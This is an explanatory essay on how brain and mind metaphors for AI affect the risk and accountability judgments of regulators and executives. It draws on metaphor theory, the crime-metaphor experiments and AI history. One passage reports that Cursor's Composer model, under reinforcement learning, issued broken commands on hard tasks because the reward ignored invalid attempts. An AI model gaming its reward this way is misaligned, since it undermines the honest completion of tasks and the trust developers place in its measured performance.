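# How brain and mind metaphors for AI affect the risk judgments of regulators and executives

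## What "neural", "learning", "thinking" and "understanding" mean in AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks such as writing text, sorting applications or recognising faces. People describe them largely in words borrowed from brains and minds. Brain terms are biological words such as "neural", "neuron" and "synapse", while mental terms are words for human mental activity, such as "learn", "think", "understand", "know" and "decide". Does calling a system neural, or saying that it learns or understands, change how an official or an executive judges its reliability and who is liable when it fails?

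*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a Brookings policy commentary, argues that human-like wording encourages too much trust and shifts perceived agency away from the companies and institutions that build and use a system. It also grants that some of the terms have legitimate technical origins, such as "machine learning", which described the optimisation of parameters from data. To tell whether an official has misread a word, one has to know what engineers mean by it. "Neural" and "learning" have exact technical meanings. The meaning of "thinking" is fairly clear, but there is no agreed meaning for "understanding".

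### One neuron, one training step

A neural network is a set of simple calculating units in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. Engineers call the units neurons because biological neurons loosely inspired them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review meant to inform policy, explains. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In most networks, the unit then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero, before passing on the result. Replacing negative results with zero would change nothing in the example below.

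Take a neuron with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1. Its output is

0.8 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose the right answer for the training example, called the target, is 1. The error is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The developer needs a measure of error, called the loss, and can use half the squared error, which here is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. With this loss, the slope is minus the error times the input. The bias behaves like a weight on a constant input of 1. The training program multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or bias.

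| Quantity | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.83 |
| Second weight | −0.4 | −0.15 | −0.385 |
| Bias | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.13 |
| Output | 0.7 | | 0.7675 |
| Loss | 0.045 | | 0.027 |

The error has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.2325. Each further step on the same example shrinks it by the same factor, so after ten steps in all the output would be about 0.98. "Learning" means repeating this adjustment over billions of weights and vast numbers of examples. In a language model, the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a real text, and the loss is calculated differently, but the weights still move in the direction that reduces it.

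The update step also changed the neuron's output for inputs of 1 and 1, which no example covered, from 0.5 to 0.575. Anyone can work out such a change for two weights, but nobody can for billions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how, as a result, engineers who know the hardware and the sequence of multiplications exactly still fail to predict many of the capabilities that come out of them. The word "neural" is therefore relevant to a buyer judging reliability, because it means that the maker fitted numbers to examples and that there may be no written rule to inspect, but it doesn't indicate the system's error rate.

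### What "it learns" covers

The phrase "the system learns" can mislead, because most AI products do not learn while in use. Developers first train a model, which is the network with its final weights, and then release it. Engineers call later use inference, and it ordinarily produces output without updating the weights. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper proposing a way round this restriction, says people almost always use neural models this way. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the consequence for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools: an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. An executive who hears "it learns" and expects the mistakes to fade with use is therefore wrong about most products.

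Fixed weights make an AI system easier to vouch for. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates: a benchmark report, a red-team review (testers trying to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. These all apply to one specific set of weights, so if the weights change, they no longer describe the model in use.

"Learning" also covers the exceptions, which differ from one another. In one, Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, left the model's weights unchanged and gave the agent a store of written rules to extend after each task. On 97 simulated banking tasks, telling the agent only whether it was right or wrong raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and giving it corrections after the fact raised the rate to 2.6 times the baseline.

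Cursor, a company that makes programming software, keeps adjusting the weights of its coding model, Composer, after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes using reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on rewards. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights accordingly, tests the result and ships a new version as often as every five hours. At first the reward calculation discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, and Composer came to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers write that the model "figured out" this gap. In terms of weights, training moved them toward whatever the reward favoured, and the reward calculation failed to penalise broken commands.

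The EU's AI Act adds another sense of "learning". It uses "adaptiveness" to mean self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change during use, and a system can count as AI without them, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise machine learning in a product that has no self-learning in the Act's sense.

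### "Thinking" as text before the answer

When an AI product displays the word "thinking", the word usually refers to text that the model produces before its answer. A language model produces output one token at a time, and developers have found that it solves hard problems more accurately if it first produces a long intermediate passage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such products reasoning systems and the passages chains of thought. It illustrates them with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate text answered "sugar cube" and justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and chose the coffee beans.

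Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that nobody should rely on such a passage to show how the model reached its answer. They point out that in training, a checking program typically scores only the final answer, not the steps before it, and the weights are adjusted to favor sequences that end in correct answers. In one set of experiments, they trained models on mazes paired with step-by-step logs from a standard search algorithm, so they could check every log the models later produced. The validity of a log was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct. Models trained on logs from the wrong mazes did at least as well as models trained on the right ones.

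A maze model is very different from a commercial product, but a related question-answering experiment with general pretrained models supported the same conclusion. The argument does not dispute the gain in accuracy. "It thinks before it answers" is decent evidence that a model does better on average at hard problems, but steps that read well are poor evidence that a particular answer is right. Buyers of the leading models seldom see those steps anyway. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the actual text and show at most a summary.

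### "Understanding" and its rival definitions

Keller and Eisenmann observe that "understanding" has no universally agreed, rigorous definition, and the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. The book's sceptical case draws on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language. A system that defines symbols only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

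*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, sorts definitions of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, a system understands a subject if it performs well enough at it. On model-based accounts, it needs the right internal structure. The paper's example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher but EQUATION has the better internal structure, so two scientists who agree on every fact can disagree about which program understands falling objects.

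That dispute matters to a buyer because systems can differ in how they handle new cases. If the table holds only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Used with care, "understands" could inform an official about how a system handles new cases, which a test score leaves out. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a definition of this kind, in which a system understands if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, and argues that current systems often meet it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding, which are forming concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a compact rule that replaces memorised facts. Keller and Eisenmann add that a simple training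 objective, such as predicting the next token, does not imply simple processing inside the model.

Brookings states flatly that AI systems do not possess understanding, which is true under some of these definitions but false under Freeborn's. Rather than call mental terms false, critics would do better to object that a vendor can write "understands" without defining it, and that a reader who doesn't have a technical definition in mind is likely to assume the human meaning.

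### What goes into a risk judgment

A risk judgment is a decision-maker's estimate of how often a system fails, how bad the failures are and who should answer for them. For example, the director of a benefits agency considering software to flag suspicious claims needs to estimate how often it will flag claims wrongly, what a wrong flag does to a family whose payments stop, and whether the vendor, the agency or the caseworker should answer for it. Perceived accountability, or who people feel is responsible, can easily differ from enforceable accountability, or who can be sanctioned or made to pay. A sentence in a brochure might change who people feel is responsible without changing the contract.

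Suppose one brochure describes a product as "a neural system that learns from past claims and understands documents", and another describes the same product, with the same error rate, as "a statistical model, fitted to past claims, that extracts data from documents". If a director judges the product differently depending on the brochure, that is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by a change in wording while the facts stay the same. But different wording can also reflect different facts. A "reasoning model" often outperforms a plain one on hard problems, so a director who trusts it more for such work may be well informed.

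*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anthropomorphisation "by description" from anthropomorphisation by design. The first, which is the subject here, is text that attributes human traits to a system. The second puts human-like features into the system itself, such as a name, a voice or first-person speech. The paper sorts descriptive language into four overlapping classes: words that present the machine as a knower (know, believe, decide), an agent (collect, monitor, choose), an organism (neurons, synapses) or a conversational partner (ask, tell).

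Evidence about how an AI system is designed does not necessarily apply to how it is described. A voice affects someone who is using the system, but an official may know the system only from a briefing paper. Brookings covers both design and description. It says that realistic voices and named personas raise trust, which is a point about design, but its recommendations mostly concern the wording of statutes. The intermediate text of reasoning models is a borderline case. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which users were more likely to accept incorrect answers when shown that text or a summary of it. The researchers varied what appeared alongside the answer, so their finding is about design, even though such text is usually introduced as "thinking".

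### From word to decision, in two directions

If these words distort risk judgments, they would do so in three steps. A word leads someone to form a belief about the system, by analogy with the people and brains the word usually describes. That belief shifts their estimate of reliability or of blame, and the estimate changes a decision.

The word "understands" can raise or lower a reader's estimate of risk. If the agency's director takes it to mean that the system is competent, she expects fewer wrong flags and assigns fewer staff to check them. If she takes it to mean that the system acts independently, she may expect unpredictable behaviour and refuse the purchase. The second reading can also leave her estimate of the errors unchanged but lead her to hold "the AI" responsible for them instead of the vendor. Brookings warns of over-trust and also of a public misconception that AI systems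 are beyond human control. Both may occur, in different readers, but they have opposite effects on the estimate of risk.

Comments from ordinary survey participants show that people interpret descriptions of AI in unpredictable ways. Inie and colleagues asked people to choose between fictitious products, one described in human-like language and the other in plainer wording, and gave them the option to explain their choices. One participant preferred a plainly described legal product because it "doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate". Another would trust an email assistant "more than any AI" after reading that it used automatic pattern matching, which was the researchers' plainer wording for AI. Both participants took the plainer wording to mean that the product was not AI. Because the comments were optional, they can't establish how common such reactions are,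 but they do show that brain terms can lower confidence and that plain wording can also mislead.

If half of a group of officials took "understands" as a reason for confidence and half as a reason for alarm, their average risk rating might not change, just as if nobody had noticed the word. An experiment that records only the final rating cannot distinguish these cases, but one that also asks what people believe about the system might. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of decision-support AI, allows for such differences between people by modeling perceived risk as dependent on how human-like they find a system and on their cognitive trust, which is roughly their confidence in its competence.

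A metaphor can change someone's risk estimate without changing their decision. If the agency's purchasing rules set a maximum rate of wrong flags and require a trial on old claims, the brochure may influence the director's opinion of the software without affecting whether she buys it.

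## How a metaphor transfers beliefs from one thing to another

A metaphor describes one thing in words that literally apply to another. Someone who takes it seriously may come to believe something about the first thing because they already believe it about the second. An official who reads that a neural system learns from past claims already has opinions about brains and learning, and if nobody explains the engineering, she has to rely on them. Philosophers and psychologists have described this transfer in enough detail to suggest which beliefs she will carry over. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the transfer changes people's judgments.

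### Common opinions as raw material

In *More about metaphor* (1977), the philosopher Max Black restated the "interaction view" from his earlier essay "Metaphor". On this view, a metaphor describes a primary subject in words borrowed from a secondary subject, which Black treats as a whole system of implications. Someone who hears "Marriage is a zero-sum game" starts from what she knows of such games, that they are contests between two opponents in which one wins only at the other's expense. She then forms matching claims about marriage, that it is a struggle between two contestants in which each gains only what the other loses. The metaphor emphasizes some features of marriage and hides others.

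The implications usually come from what Aristotle called *endoxa*, the opinions current in a community, which needn't be true, although a speaker can supply new ones. A neuroscientist and a purchasing director who both read "the system works like a brain" draw on different opinions. The director's are mostly about people, such as that they remember, learn from mistakes and can explain themselves. Black also denies that a metaphor has a standard response, since the same statement can receive different and partly conflicting readings. This fits the survey comments that Inie and colleagues collected, in which one participant took "neural networks" as a reason to expect less accuracy. Because readings vary, nobody can establish the effect of a brochure by analysing its text without asking its readers.

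In *Metaphor and theory change*, the philosopher Richard Boyd (1993) stresses that, on Black's view, a metaphor can succeed without the speaker and hearer sharing any definite point of likeness. Boyd introduced the idea of a theory-constitutive metaphor, which scientists use to state a theory because they don't yet have literal words for it. His leading example was the description of the mind as a computer. By that standard, "neuron" in an AI manual is a convenience, because an engineer can replace it with "weighted sum plus a constant". "Understands" is much closer to a theory-constitutive metaphor, since researchers have no agreed literal substitute for it.

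Boyd's example runs in the opposite direction to "the network is a brain", and the two metaphors may reinforce each other. Black held that a metaphor also changes how people see the secondary subject. Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that computer metaphors have influenced theories of the mind and how philosophers evaluate those theories. A reader who already thinks of the brain as a sort of computer is unlikely to notice the metaphor when a vendor compares a computer to a brain.

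In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that everyday phrases belong to systems, so that people who "attack a position" and "win" an argument are drawing on a single conceptual metaphor, argument as war. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* summarises the theory as claiming that such metaphors determine how people think and act. If that is right, "learns", "knows" and "decides" are parts of one metaphor of the machine as a person, and removing one of them from a brochure would change little, because the reader meets the others elsewhere. An experiment that swaps a single word could then find no effect even if the whole vocabulary had a large one. But the support for such theories came largely from the analysis of language, and a pattern in how people talk doesn't prove that they reason the same way.

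### Structure mapping, applied to "the network is a brain"

Black left it fairly open which implications a hearer will pick. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for this choice. Her theory represents a person's knowledge as statements about attributes and relations. An attribute concerns a single object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more objects, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links other relations, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)].

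Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, and then follows three rules:

1. Discard attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution all depend on one another, while heat has no part in that system.

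These rules depend on the form of a person's knowledge, not on whether the result is true. Gentner says that an analogy can convey inappropriate conclusions, and she treats the hearer's check on plausibility separately. Most officials, unlike engineers, can't make that check for a neural network.

To support the theory, Gentner reports studies in which people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges sorted the statements into attributes and relations. People wrote more relations than attributes, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most relational information. These studies are decent evidence of how people interpret an isolated sentence, but they don't show how strongly people then believe what they wrote.

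Gentner's paper doesn't discuss AI, but her rules are easy to apply to it. Neurons correspond to units, synapses to weights, and experience to training examples. The brain's attributes, such as being grey and wet, don't carry over to software, but three relations do.

| Relation in the brain | Counterpart in the network | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons connect to other neurons | Units pass numbers to units in the next layer | Yes |
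| Some connections are stronger than others | A larger weight gives an input more influence | Yes, loosely |
| Experience changes connections, and so changes behaviour | Training examples change the weights, and so change the output | In training, but ordinarily not in use |

The last relation is causal, and it is the most informative part of the comparison. In people's knowledge of each other, however, it is part of a longer chain in which someone makes a mistake, hears about it, regrets it and does better next time. By the systematicity principle, a reader is more likely to import a belief from such a chain than an isolated fact. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect errors about correction and improvement, which bear directly on risk, and few errors about what the system is made of.

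One such error is "it learns, so the mistake will not recur". Suppose the benefits agency's software wrongly flags 200 claims a month. If its weights are fixed and the claims stay similar, it will wrongly flag 2,400 in a year. A director who assumes that the software learns on the job, and that its errors will halve every quarter, expects 600, then 300, 150 and 75, for a total of 1,125. She has underestimated the errors by more than half, and by the autumn she will probably have reassigned the staff who check for them. Her assumption would be reasonable about a new employee. It could also be right about one of the few products whose makers keep updating them from use, but she would need to check the contract or the test results to find out.

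Readers may also assume that the software has common sense. A clerk who can read a medical certificate will also notice that it is dated next year, because the two skills go together in people. A director who expects the same of the software will think it can catch absurd cases that nobody listed, so she will underestimate how often and how badly it will fail on unusual claims. Some current systems would catch the date, but "neural" applies equally to a large language model and to a tiny network that only reads postcodes, so she can't tell from the word which she is buying.

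The third belief the metaphor adds is that someone can reprimand the system. Reprimanding a person makes them less likely to repeat a mistake and also marks who was at fault. A developer can retrain a model to make a repeat less likely, but the model has no job, money or licence to lose. A director who blames the software may feel that she has dealt with a failure once the vendor reports that the system "has been corrected". She can make this mistake about who should answer for the failure even when her estimate of the system's error rate is perfect.

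Comparing AI to a brain can also make a reader too pessimistic. Brains tire, get bored and have moods, so a reader who assumes the same of AI will expect it to make worse decisions at the end of a long week. A program multiplying fixed weights doesn't have this problem. Structure mapping produces the beliefs that could transfer, but which ones a reader accepts depends on what she already knows and worries about.

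Wording also matters because it supplies the comparison. In its review of earlier research, Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) reports that people often fail to recall a helpful parallel case even when it is in their memory, and that they tend to recall cases that share surface features with the problem. Other researchers later disputed these conclusions. An official might understand a claims model well by comparing it to a forecasting formula fitted to last year's figures. But if the brochure says "neural", the word suggests a brain, and she may never think of the formula.

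### Metaphors that set a policy problem

The metaphor officials use can determine what kind of problem they think they have. Donald Schön, a scholar of professional practice at MIT, used the term "generative metaphor" for carrying a frame or perspective from one domain to another, in a chapter of that name (1993; first published in 1979). His main case was urban housing. According to UIA's encyclopedia entry *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, planners who saw a slum as a blight or disease wanted to cut it out, while those who saw it as a natural community wanted to strengthen it. Schön thought that facts alone could not resolve such conflicts, because each side had already used its metaphor to select the relevant facts.

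He argued that people "already think" about policy in such metaphors, usually without noticing, and that they should spell them out and look for where the comparison fails. After a month of wrong flags, the agency's managers could agree on the exact error rate and still want different responses. Those who think of the software as a trainee will want closer supervision and some patience. Those who think of it as a faulty appliance will want the vendor to fix it or give them a refund.

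Schön argued from cases, so he could not separate a metaphor's influence from that of the interests and values that came with it. Experimenters can isolate the metaphor's influence by changing only the metaphor.

### The crime experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*. They first asked 28 people what to do about a literal virus infecting a city or a literal beast preying on one. People wanted to trace the virus and prevent its spread, and to hunt the beast and kill or cage it. The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime statistics.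 When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group and 56% of the virus group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, over social reform.

Four online experiments with American adults followed. The table shows the share of coded answers that favoured enforcement. For the last two experiments, it instead shows the share of people who chose to look into the police or prisons when offered four topics.

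| Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Answers | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report, with matching verbs | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a synonym task before the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of topic | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, choice of topic | 172 | 31% | 36% |

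The synonym task tested whether the word alone was enough to change people's views. People who had just thought of another word for "beast" were no more likely to favor enforcement, so word association doesn't explain the other results. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence, which led Thibodeau and Boroditsky to conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the facts that follow it. If so, "a neural system that learns" would influence readers more in the opening line of a briefing than in its last paragraph. However, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's conclusion depends on one fairly small experiment.

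Only 3% of participants in the first experiment, 7% in the second and 15% in the fourth named the metaphor as what had influenced them. Most pointed to the statistics, which both groups had seen. An official may be sincere but wrong about whether the word "neural" influenced her.

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review that traces metaphors through five stages of technology policy, notes a limit of the crime result, which is that a majority favored enforcement under both metaphors, though a smaller one under "virus". This is true of the answers as the researchers first sorted them. In the second experiment, however, they also asked participants what a police officer's role was, and used the replies to reclassify those who had simply proposed more police. After this change, 59% of the beast group and 37% of the virus group supported enforcement, so it no longer had a majority under "virus".

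A later paper by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, again found an effect when people chose from a list of policies, even among those who could not remember the metaphor.

### The dispute over the crime experiments

None of these experiments had a group that read a neutral text. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added such a group, whose report opened "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the original report's other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have strengthened the metaphor's effect. Participants ranked five policies and received a score from 0 to 2 for the number of enforcement measures in their top two.

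They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. The last is the most informative because the researchers calculated that they needed about 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and the first three experiments had less than a 30% chance. In the large experiment, the average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem", so the beast group was, if anything, slightly less inclined to enforcement. Reading about crime did shift people toward enforcement, whatever the wording. In the two experiments that asked for preferences beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15.

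Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), raters put these programmes at 59 in 2011, but new raters put them at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, they found the metaphor effect in the data from Steen and colleagues' large experiment and in a new sample of 526 people. They also objected that "problem" is a poor neutral word because it differs from "beast" and "virus" in vividness as well as in being literal.

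Changing how policies are coded after a null result is known invites suspicion, even with a survey to justify the change. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it avoids this coding problem. It offered 521 people only two options, more street patrols or reformed education, and the researchers again report an effect. Still, a result is fragile if it can disappear when one of five policies is put in the other category.

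A smaller study in German did little to settle the question. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave the original task to 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. But their p-value of 0.034 came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction; the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. They had also dropped the 26% of answers that proposed reform and enforcement equally. When they included those answers, as the original procedure required, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

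Reviews that pool many experiments suggest that metaphors typically have a small effect on attitudes. Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), found an average correlation of only about 0.07 between metaphorical rather than literal wording and attitudes, or about half a percent of the variation between people. Effects were larger under favourable conditions, such as a fresh metaphor for a familiar subject. For politics, a systematic review by Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues (2017) found that scholars who analyse political texts usually report strong effects, while experiments on readers give weaker and more mixed results. The experiments deserve more weight here, since an analyst who finds a metaphor in a speech hasn't measured its effect on the audience.

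The crime studies make it plausible that a metaphor for AI can shift which remedy people favour, but they give no reason to expect a large shift from a single word. The results may not apply to regulators and executives, because the participants were students and members of the public, without the budgets, colleagues and legal advice that an official has. The studies compared two metaphors, "beast" and "virus", that suggest different remedies, whereas for AI the alternative to "neural" or "learns" is plain technical wording. Participants were also not asked how likely a policy was to fail.

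### Do worn-out words still carry anything?

"Machine learning" has been a technical term for decades, and most people who use it aren't thinking of how children learn. Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner's *The Career of Metaphor* (2005) argues that people understand a new metaphor by comparing the two things, much as structure mapping describes. With repeated use, the borrowed word acquires a second, more abstract meaning, and people then place the new thing in that category. "Bottleneck" now means anything that holds up a flow, and people can understand it without picturing a bottle. In Bowdle and Gentner's experiments, people preferred "X is like Y" for new figurative comparisons and "X is Y" for familiar ones, which fits a move from comparing to categorising.

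On this account, an engineer who reads "the model learns" retrieves a stored technical meaning, the fitting of weights to examples, without any beliefs about pupils. A benefits director may have no such stored meaning. She then either compares the model to a human learner or, more likely, reads "learns" as the everyday verb, with all its usual implications. The term can therefore lead her to apply beliefs about human learners to the model, and the engineers who wrote the brochure are unlikely to notice because it no longer has that effect on them.

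Speakers can also revive old metaphors. Black proposed sorting them into extinct, dormant and active ones. "Muscle", from the Latin for "little mouse", is extinct, while "obligation" is dormant because a speaker can usefully restore its idea of bondage. "Machine learning" on its own looks dormant, but saying "It learns from its mistakes, just as your staff do" makes the metaphor active again.

In *Hunting for AI metaphors* (2024), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich thinks that "neural network" is perhaps the least dangerous of the old AI metaphors, because it lacks the thick meaning of a word like "reasoning", and that "learning" will probably become literal if it hasn't already. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the mapping above, since most people have few firm beliefs about neurons to carry over to AI and many about learning and reasoning. However, if the effects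 in the crime experiments are real, even familiar metaphors can influence people's judgments. Crime "plaguing" a city is a stock phrase, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky chose their metaphors partly because people already talk about crime in those terms.

### Irrelevant neuroscience, the nearest test of "neural"

"Neural" might impress people because it sounds scientific, without transferring any particular belief about brains. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation that was either sound or circular, merely restating the phenomenon. Half of the explanations also included a remark about brain scans or brain areas that added nothing to the logic.

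The readers were 81 adults without training in neuroscience, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts. The untrained adults and the students found explanations, especially circular ones, more satisfying when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, so one course was apparently not enough to prevent the effect. The experts did not find such explanations more satisfying, and they rated sound explanations lower when the irrelevant material was present.

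Unlike the crime result, this one has held up fairly well. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and again found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. Adding brain images to the text did not raise ratings further, and neuroscience was more persuasive than equally irrelevant material from other sciences, including the prestigious "hard" ones. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that across several sciences, people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic level, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when the reference adds nothing to the explanation. Neuroscience may therefore appeal partly because it seems to show the underlying mechanism.

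A vendor could benefit from the same preference by calling a product "neural", which may make a buyer feel that she knows how it works. But the studies differ from a purchasing decision in several ways. Participants judged explanations of human behaviour, which does depend on the brain, and the added material was a whole statement about the brain rather than one adjective in a product's name. They also rated only how satisfying an explanation was, and a director can be satisfied with an explanation of how software works and still expect the software to make many mistakes.

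## The dispute within AI over mental terms

A metaphor misleads readers only if it gives them false beliefs. If a claims system did improve with every mistake, a benefits director who inferred this from the word "learns" would be right. AI researchers have argued for half a century about whether mental terms fit the systems they build. Some think the terms make people overrate machines, and others think avoiding them makes people underrate machines. The machines have changed a great deal since the dispute began, so an argument that was right about a 1976 program may be wrong about a 2026 model.

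### From nerve cells to "thinking" machines

Computing borrowed the word "neuron" from biology. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells in which a cell fires only if its inputs reach a threshold. They showed that networks of such cells could carry out logical operations, and so described the brain as a logic machine. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann applied the comparison to a computer in his draft report on the EDVAC, an early stored-program machine. He cited McCulloch and Pitts, described the computer as having "organs" and a "memory", and likened its input and output devices to sensory and motor neurons.

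The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence, including learning, if someone could describe that feature precisely enough. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon went further and told an audience that machines "that think, that learn and that create" already existed.

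In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, running on a large computer. After fifty attempts, it could tell left from right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The exaggeration therefore didn't come only from journalists.

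### Mental terms and the state

From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman in *Strategic Computing* (2002). They describe the goal as a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. DARPA's plan tied this goal to three military products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy.

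Congress was therefore paying for abilities that DARPA had described in mental terms. But it had other reasons to fund the work, since Japan had just announced its own "fifth generation" computer project, and the three products offered each of the armed services something it wanted. We can't tell from one case how much the mental terms influenced the decision. The systems built under the initiative fell short of the abilities described. Mitchell reports that they were brittle and often failed in situations their makers hadn't foreseen. She also quotes a 1984 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott that funding might collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". About five years later, funding for AI and confidence in it did fall.

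In the Soviet Union, comparing machines with minds was for a time politically dangerous. Slava Gerovitch's history *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) describes how the Soviet press of the early 1950s attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers building computers for military calculations kept brain analogies out of print and presented the machines as tools for arithmetic. After Stalin's death, scientists defended cybernetics in public, and in 1961 the Communist Party endorsed it in its programme. The attacks restricted what scientists could publish but didn't stop the state from acquiring computers. Buyers don't need to rely on a metaphor when they have a definite job for a machine and can check whether it does that job, as the military could.

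### Names that assume what they should prove

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum became a critic after watching people use his program ELIZA (1966), which in its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and rephrased it by rule, so that a complaint about "my boyfriend" came back as a remark about "your boyfriend". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she typed. Some psychiatrists thought ELIZA could develop into automated therapy.

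He argues that feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding, because people felt that ELIZA understood them even though it had no representation of what the words meant. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that every later program also lacks such a representation. It is also about conversational design, and an official reading a briefing paper is not conversing with a program.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, accused his fellow AI researchers of fooling themselves with names. Programmers of the time used mental terms in their code, for example by calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The name doesn't change what the program can do, but people who read it tend to credit the program with understanding, and the programmer is the most likely to do so. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics".

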